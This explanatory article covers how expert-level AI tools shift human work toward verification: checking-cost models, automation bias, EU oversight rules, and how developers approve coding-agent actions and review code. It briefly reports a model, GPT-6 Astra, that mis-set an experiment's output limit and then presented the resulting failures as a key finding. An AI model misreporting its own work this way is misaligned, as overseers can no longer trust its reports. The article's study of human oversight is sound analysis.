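# How expert-level AI assistance changes human verification and the division of expert work

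## What an expert-level assistant is and what it leaves to people

Expert-level AI assistance is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools that do a given kind of task about as well as most specialists, but that start work only when a person asks and whose results a person must accept before anyone relies on them. For example, a programmer reads and approves code that a model wrote, or a doctor signs a note that software drafted from a recorded consultation. These tools shift people's effort from producing work to verifying (or checking) it, which means finding out whether an output is right before relying on it. They may also change who does the work, since a novice with a good enough tool can produce things that used to require a specialist.

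### Performance and autonomy

The quality of a tool's output is a separate matter from how much the tool may do without a person. This distinction owes much to *Position*, the 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that proposed "Levels of AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The paper ranks performance against people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th, an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

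Autonomy has its own scale, from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the AI works by itself. At level 1 the person controls the task and hands the AI mundane parts of it, such as checking grammar. At level 2, "AI as a Consultant", the AI takes a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it. At level 3 the person and the AI work as equals, and at level 4 the AI leads the work while the person gives guidance or does subtasks.

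An expert-level assistant belongs at or near level 2 for autonomy and above the middle for performance. Being as good as most specialists is a lower bar than the 90th percentile that DeepMind's paper uses for "Expert" performance, so a tool can be expert-level in the ordinary sense without meeting the paper's definition. The paper also calls level 4 of autonomy "Expert", but that level isn't based on percentiles.

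Some definitions combine performance and autonomy. OpenAI's charter, one of the nine cases that Morris and colleagues examine, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that outperformed every lawyer but acted only on instructions would not meet that definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, credits the DeepMind framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but objects that the step from human percentiles to levels needs further specification. The objection also applies to assistants. A tool may draft contracts better than the median adult who can draft one but worse than the median contract lawyer, so whether it is expert-level depends on who counts as a specialist.

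The performance and autonomy scales correlate. Morris and colleagues write that better performance "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not determine it, and that developers may sensibly choose less autonomy than a system could handle. They compare this to self-driving cars. Even if fully automated cars were on sale, a learner or an examiner would still have reasons to want a car that a person drives. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision. It describes one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and environment at each level.

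### Why a capable tool may still wait for a person

Autonomy is the ability and permission to carry out a task from start to finish without a person requesting or accepting each result. A tool may lack autonomy because it isn't capable of this, because a rule forbids it, or because its users prefer to keep the decision themselves.

AI models still often lack the ability to do expert work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from the daily work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That is a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work had a person submitted it. Someone still has to check the work behind a write-up. In a pilot experiment on other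 models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes an experiment in which a person chose to limit what the assistant did. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter about upcoming public works projects, read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues, and asked whether it could start sending out public-records requests. Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead, because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them a poor product. His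 choice therefore rested partly on doubt about the model's ability, and in practice choice and doubt about ability will often be hard to separate.

By late 2026, AI's inability to do a task explains less of what is left to people than it once did. Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the company's newest model under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including these two, on Epoch's real work tasks, none met the standard expected of an employee. Models already meet that standard on smaller, better-defined pieces of work. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first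 try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As models become able to do more tasks this well, the reason a person still signs off will more often be a rule or a preference, and withholding autonomy will then also affect who gains from the tool.

### A rule that keeps people in charge

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this kind in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in the version of 27 July 2026. The article applies to "high-risk" systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

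The article also names automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examine the legal implications of this wording, stress that the duty falls on providers. The maker of a recruitment tool must therefore help a personnel officer whom it will never meet avoid relying on the tool too readily.

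For most systems, Article 14 requires that a person *can* step in. It doesn't specify how many outputs the person must review or what share of errors they must find, so a system could satisfy these design duties even if its overseer approved every output without checking it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

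None of this binds anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most high-risk duties when it came into force on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start on 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Cobalt, a law firm, says that date covers certain uses in recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and border control. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles has until 2 August 2028. Cobalt says the duties were delayed because the technical standards and the Commission's guidelines are not ready.

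### How a reviewer goes wrong

A person with the power to reject a tool's output can err by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting or ignoring it when it is right (under-reliance). The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation well before language models existed. As an invented example, suppose that a tool produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and that a reviewer rules on each.

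| | Output is right | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 84 | 4 (over-reliance) | 88 |
| Reviewer rejects | 6 (under-reliance) | 6 (errors caught) | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The catch rate, the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, is 6 out of 10. The other four are escaped errors, meaning they pass the check and somebody uses them. The acceptance rate, the easiest figure for a manager to collect, is almost no guide to the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected all 10 wrong outputs and 2 right ones would also accept 88.

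Suppose the tool improves until 98 outputs in 100 are right, while the reviewer's skill stays the same. The reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, now 1.2 on average, and still wrongly rejects one right output in fifteen, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in six rejections are now justified, compared with half for the weaker tool. A reviewer who learns this from experience will reasonably start to defer to the tool, and will then be less prepared to catch the rare errors. Over-reliance can therefore result from sensible behavior, and automation bias is only the part of it that the evidence doesn't justify.

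Psychologists and engineers knew much of this from factories and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plant operators whose job had been reduced to watching an automatic system and taking over when it failed. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which tends to be the hard part. Skills fade without use, so the person who must step in during an emergency is out of practice. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no standard to judge it by, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".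 The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest spending on training, because they seldom require a person to step in. Some of this carries over poorly to office work. Bainbridge's operators had seconds or minutes to act, whereas a lawyer reviewing a draft may have an afternoon, and Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But office workers' skills can also fade, and they too have trouble judging a tool that is better than they are.

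Time pressure only partly explains why people fail to catch an automated system's errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects experts. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. The review concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. The experiments concerned older decision aids and automated systems, so their results do not give the size of the effect for a chatbot that gives fluent arguments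 for its answers. They are still a reason to doubt Article 14's remedy for automation bias, which is to keep overseers aware of it. They are also a reason not to assume that a second reviewer doubles the protection, since both reviewers may rely on the same output.

### Four forms of checking

Organizations that want a human check have to decide what the person will look at. The most obvious arrangement is for a person to read every output before anyone uses it. The EU's rule for biometric matches works this way, with two reviewers. This arrangement gives reviewers a chance to catch every error that is visible in the finished work, but no others. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment, for example, would have been hard to catch from the write-up alone.

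Checking every step would have caught it more easily, because somebody would have seen the output limit before the runs began. With this method, a person approves each action as the tool proposes it. This is the natural choice when an action could do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending a payment. But the person must review a long stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless, which is close to the monotonous watching that Bainbridge's operators could not keep up.

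Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every output. The reviewer examines, say, 10 outputs out of 100 and infers how good the rest are. This gives an estimate of the error rate but does very little to stop particular errors. If 10 of the 100 outputs are wrong, a sample of 10 will contain one of them on average, and about one time in three it will contain none. Errors outside the sample go through unchecked. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the harm from an error compares with the effort of a check.

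In review by exception, people look only at the cases that a rule, score or alert flags. Bainbridge thought some version of this was unavoidable for rare faults, because people cannot watch for them unaided. The share of errors caught is the share flagged multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer recognizes. If the alert flags 80% of the errors and the reviewer recognizes 60% of those, the check finds 48%, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 80%. Bainbridge also asked who would notice when the alarm was not working. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot notice this unless someone also draws a random sample of the unflagged ones.

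## How much checking pays

The value of a check depends on how often the tool is wrong, how long its errors take to find, and how much harm an error does if nobody finds it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these in a simple model. The model gives a checking threshold: the error rate below which a check would prevent too little harm to justify the time it takes. It also gives the number of minutes worth spending on a check above that threshold.

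### A model of checking

Suppose a tool gives a worker a draft that contains an error with probability q. The worker sets aside V minutes to check it. If there is an error, finding it takes k minutes on average and repairing it takes R minutes. An error the worker misses takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

Longer checks find more errors, but with diminishing returns. Lijo takes the formula for this from the naval search theory of the 1940s, in which the chance of not yet having found a target shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. A check of V minutes misses an error with probability e^(−V/k), so a check of k minutes misses 37% of errors and one twice as long misses 14%. From the moment the draft arrives, its expected cost in minutes is

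V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/k)) × R + e^(−V/k) × c]

Catching an error saves c − R minutes, because the worker spends R on the repair and nobody has to spend c. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about q/k, so that minute saves about q(c − R)/k minutes. It pays for itself only if the saving is more than one minute, which means that q must be above

q0 = k/(c − R)

This is the checking threshold. As the check goes on, the chance that the draft contains an error the worker hasn't found falls from q to q × e^(−V/k). The worker should stop when it reaches q0, since any further minute would cost more than it saves. Setting the two equal and solving for V gives the best checking time:

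V = k × ln(q/q0)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but takes up 600 minutes if it is missed. Checking therefore saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Tool's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
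| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

A tool that errs a tenth as often saves the worker more than 11 minutes per draft, but the finished work contains just as many errors because the worker spends less time checking. Above the threshold, a better tool therefore speeds up the work without reducing the errors left in it. Quality improves only when the tool is so good that the worker stops checking.

Making errors easier to find does improve quality. If links to sources or automatic tests halved the time needed to find an error, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. With the tool that errs 10% of the time, the best check would shrink from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many errors would be missed. With the tool that errs 1% of the time, the best check would grow from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because more checking would be worth the time.

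### The cost of trusting too much

All this assumes the worker knows the error rate. Suppose the tool errs 10% of the time but the worker believes it errs 1% of the time. The worker then checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. Counting repairs, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the additional missed errors waste about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate wastes much less time. A worker who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is spends about 7 unnecessary minutes checking each draft.

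Showing that a tool no longer needs checking also takes a lot of checking. Someone has to audit drafts thoroughly and count the errors. If the true error rate were exactly at the 0.85% threshold, 352 drafts in a row would be free of errors only 5% of the time, so a team that wants 95% confidence needs 352 clean audits in a row on that kind of task. (As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the threshold.) A tool with an error rate of 0.5% is good enough to go unchecked, but it would still produce at least one error in 352 drafts about 83% of the time, and the team would then need a larger sample.

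### How far to trust the formula

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that the worker never mistakes a correct passage for an error, and that the worker decides in advance how long to check. The exact results also depend on the exponential search formula. With other search curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changes as the tool improves. If the worker stops at the first error found, slightly more errors escape with a better tool (0.77% of drafts at an error rate of 10%, against 0.60% at 30%). But with any search curve, a worker who overrates the tool never checks more, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who rates it accurately.

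Lijo tested some of this on AI reviewers, not on people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from companies' quarterly filings, some with a planted error. It could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes of work and an escaped error as ten hours lost, so a full check saved time on average if the drafting tool erred more than 4.5% of the time. The formula implies that checking should rise gradually with the error rate. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it did check more at higher rates, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either every line or none.

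Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. On average, the reviewer looked up seven fewer lines, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Using the stated time values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat such claims as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

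The experiment supports the claim about over-trust, at least for one AI model that was given explicit costs. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly were also faster and more often wrong than those working without it, though they may have had little at stake. The claim that escaped errors stay level as tools improve remains untested, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error, whereas a real search rarely has such a clear end.

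### Why employers want more checking than workers do

The worker in Lijo's model counts every minute lost to an escaped error, including other people's. Real workers usually lose only some of those minutes themselves. If the person checking loses 60 of the 600 minutes, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile for that person rises from 0.85% to 10%. With a tool that errs 10% of the time, the employer would want a 12-minute check, but the worker would have no reason to check.

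*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI tool, and how hard to check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task themselves and in how many errors they catch for the same effort. Each worker's best choice is either to do everything by hand, to delegate everything and check it, or to delegate everything without checking.

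In the model, a worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either all or nothing, and a tiny difference in skill can switch a worker from one to the other. In the paper's numerical example, a worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the tool 65%. Suppose two workers are equally efficient by hand (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), but one has a verification skill of 0.35 and the other 0.36. By the paper's formulas, the first does everything by hand. The second delegates everything, puts serious effort into checking, and catches about 35% of the tool's errors.

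The second worker verifies slightly better but is now worth less to the employer. The success rate drops from 75% to about 74.3%, while the worker's effort falls by about 12%. For the worker, the saved effort is worth a little more than the lost successes. But each success matters nearly twice as much to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort, so for the employer the lost successes outweigh the saved effort.

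A better tool can lower the quality of work. Suppose the tool's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and a worker is just as efficient by hand but poor at verifying (0.1). This worker did everything by hand when the old tool was available and succeeded 75% of the time, but now delegates to the new tool without checking and succeeds 70% of the time. Quality falls even though the worker judges the tool accurately, whereas in Lijo's model a better tool leaves quality unchanged. When Huang and colleagues let workers overrate the tool, quality falls for more of them.

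These numbers are illustrative, and the switch is abrupt partly because of the straight-line assumption. When the model includes a penalty that rises faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switch becomes smoother, but the loss of quality remains. Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 cases from a diagnostic dataset. The clinician got all 14 findings right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, and took about a third less time with the help. This result is consistent with the model, but a difference of two cases is very weak evidence.

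An employer that can observe checking can narrow the gap by paying for it directly. In the model, this payment leads more workers to verify and reduces the harm from unchecked delegation, though not for everyone. A larger bonus for successful results has mixed effects, since it also costs the employer money. Workers also seem to check more when someone cares about errors. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) reports a March 2026 paper's finding that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because the errors were getting no attention.

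In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 people tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and asked them to verify values that an AI had extracted. People accepted more of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. In Lijo's formula, a few more minutes of correction would hardly change the threshold when a missed error means ten hours of lost time. Those minutes matter much more to a worker who has to make the correction but doesn't bear the consequences of missing the error.

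### People miss rare errors

Both models assume that a person who puts in more effort finds more errors, and that effort works equally well whether errors are common or rare. Experiments on visual search cast doubt on the second assumption. In a simulated baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

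The vigilance studies that Bainbridge drew on don't settle the matter. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in older vigilance experiments was fleeting, whereas a screening image stays in view until the person chooses to move on. A draft also stays in view for as long as the reader wants. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare.

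Some of the effect could be a sensible choice to spend less time looking when errors are rare. Lijo's worker does this too, and so catches a smaller share of the errors. But if that were the whole explanation, making people slow down should help. Wolfe's group tried slowing people down and six other remedies, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven raised detection of rare targets. That remedy gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they received feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Extra checking time may therefore improve detection less than the search formula implies.

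One possible reason is that people's attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title says, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Spending another five minutes on a draft helps little if the reviewer's mind is wandering.

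Adding reviewers also has limits. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examines people who label data for AI systems. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but in one experiment it did not reduce misses when only 10% of the items were targets. Each person was missing more than half of the targets, so a majority vote would usually miss them too.

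None of those experiments asked people to review an AI's work. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) reports the closest thing to a replication, an experiment in which people searched images for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock AI system. As the boxes became more accurate, people became faster and more accurate overall. But they also became more likely to make a mistake when a box surrounded something other than a target, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully at what was inside. People who overestimated the system's accuracy did much worse at finding targets it had missed. The experiment doesn't isolate the low-prevalence effect, because a more accurate system both makes errors rarer and earns more trust, as any good assistant does.

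The low-prevalence effect makes checking less valuable, but it does not cancel out the benefit of a better tool. At Wolfe's miss rates, a checker would miss 3.5 targets in 100 items if half were targets, and 0.3 if only one was. The loss of value can still be enough to make checking not worth the time. In Lijo's example, if finding an error took 10 minutes on average instead of 5 once the tool's error rate had fallen to 1%, the threshold would be 1.7%. The error rate would be below that threshold, so drafts would go unchecked and 1% would go out with an error. That is slightly more than the 0.85% that escaped when the tool's error rate was ten times as high. The doubling of search time is only a guess, because nobody has measured how much harder errors in written drafts become to find as they get rarer.

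### Review time in GDPval

Checking takes time even when the reviewer misses nothing, and that limits how much a fast tool can speed up the work. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. On the 220 tasks in the main comparison, an expert needed an estimated 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. Other experts, who did not know which version was whose, rated GPT-5's better than the human expert's 39% of the time.

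Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a finished piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues use this as the review time and assume that the expert redoes the task from scratch, which takes 404 minutes on average, whenever the AI's version isn't good enough. With GPT-5, that happens 61% of the time, so the average task takes about 4.5 minutes of waiting, 109 of review and 246 of redoing. The total is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast.

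| Model | Rated better than the expert | Speedup without review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four at producing work, but using it would have slowed the expert down.

Several of the calculation's assumptions understate how much the AI helps. An expert can often fix a flawed draft without starting again, and a draft can be usable without being better than the expert's own. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The calculation also ignores the time normally spent reviewing a human's work. Other assumptions overstate how much the AI helps. The calculation assumes that the review catches every problem,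 and it leaves out the damage from disasters, although the experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

Lijo recalculates the range without assuming that a failed draft must be completely redone. If every draft were acceptable or took no time to fix, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review, which limits the speedup to 3.56 times. A better model can bring the speedup closer to this limit, but raising the limit requires faster or fewer reviews.

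The GDPval figures date from October 2025, and GPT-5 is now several generations old. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 47% of occupations, the models of mid-2026 could make at least half of a worker's tasks much quicker. But this estimate comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show how long people spend checking.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports times for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time than experts who worked alone, on an average weighted toward occupations in larger sectors of the economy. The assisted times include writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. This is a speedup of about 1.3 times, within the range that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GPT-5, even though the Claude models were newer.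 Different people did the assisted and unassisted work, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

The assisted experts also seem to have produced better work. GLM 5.2, an AI model working alone, matched or beat their results only about half as often as it did those of the unassisted experts, although another AI model did the judging. On the tasks where GLM 5.2 did at least as well as an assisted expert, it took about 84% less time. Zeinali and colleagues could identify those tasks because they had an expert's finished version of each one to compare with. An employer without one would have to pay somebody to check GLM 5.2's work before relying on that saving.

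## Coding assistants and the approval of their actions

Software development offers the most direct measurements of how people check an AI's work. Coding tools log approvals, rejections and interruptions, and the platforms that store code record who reviewed each change. Developers can also check work more easily than most reviewers, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

### Where a developer can check

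Most of the recent evidence concerns coding agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and checks the result until it finishes the task or needs human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and Anysphere's Cursor are two popular examples.

Developers can check an agent's work at four points. Before the work starts, they can ask for a plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan. During the work, the tool can require approval for each action, and the developer can interrupt at any moment. The finished change usually goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into the shared code, which a colleague reviews.

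These checks catch different errors, so more of one can't fully make up for less of another. A plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but not the mistakes it will make in carrying the plan out. A permission prompt shows a single command, which is enough for a developer to stop files from being deleted but gives little indication of whether the new feature will work. Interrupting the agent only helps if the developer is watching. A pull request shows all the code that would be merged, but comes too late to stop a command that has already wiped a database.

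### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examines how people's use of these checks varies with experience. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent asks no permission for its actions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

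Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the rise in auto-approval may have other causes. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and people needed time to find the setting that turned this off. The heaviest users are also unusual and may have trusted the tool more from the start. The auto-approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day.

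Anthropic found a similar pattern on its public interface, which other companies use to run agents built on its models. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of the agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

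### How well people check single actions

Those figures show how often people check, but not how many errors they catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides some evidence on this, reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate is little evidence of how many errors users catch, which has to be measured by planting errors.

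Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

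Rarity alone probably doesn't explain such a low catch rate. In the simulated baggage screening described earlier, people still found 70% of the targets when only 1% of images contained one. But those people knew what they were looking for. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about dangerous commands, and many may not have been reading the prompts at all.

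The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who gains little from a correct result has little reason to check. A developer whose own company's database is at risk would presumably catch more than 13.6%, though the experiment can't show how much more. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall in the catch rate during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

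Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace permission prompts with an automated check by default. It sells the agent, and customers get more work out of an agent that stops less often. In the February study, Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That policy would suit the company. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and the testers' results support the argument. But outsiders can't inspect most of the underlying data, and Anthropic chose which comparisons to publish.

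### Is oversight eroding or moving?

People who approve nearly every command a coding assistant proposes could be giving up oversight, or they could be reviewing plans and finished work instead, where they can judge more with less effort.

There is fairly good evidence that users pay attention to plans. The same user base that rejects 3% of permission prompts rejects 39% of plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. But users may reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they prefer another approach or have a new idea after seeing the first one. Approving a sensible plan also doesn't prevent bad decisions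 in its execution, like the output limit that spoiled GPT-6 Astra's experiment at Epoch.

The evidence that users actively monitor the agent while it works is weaker. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the February results as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help only when Claude detects its own uncertainty, so they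 don't catch errors it makes confidently.

Less intervention can also be reasonable if the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Developers can also limit the damage by choosing what to delegate. The people interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks when they worked on large companies' production software. One described tasks that take an agent a "few dozen seconds to a minute". A developer can review that much work at the end without having watched every step.

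Whether oversight has really moved to results therefore depends on what happens to the finished code.

### Code review under a doubled load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It studthe effects of AI at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

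| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved without comment about twice as many as before.

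For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more of this kind of reviewing than before, even though the share of pull requests with comments fell. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The fall in the share with comments probably overstates the loss of scrutiny, because a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. That explanation doesn't apply to the ninefold rise in pull requests that no human reviewed, although software reviewed many of them.

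Each change is also larger, so it takes more reading. Cursor reports that the median pull request among its users more than doubled in size after the first week of January 2026, while the number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled. Cursor is a vendor and presents these figures as evidence that its customers are building more, but the growth in size agrees with what He and colleagues saw.

When people did review AI-written changes, He and colleagues found that the time from first human review to merging was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The delay may partly reflect harder work in the changes labeled AI-written, so AI isn't necessarily the cause.

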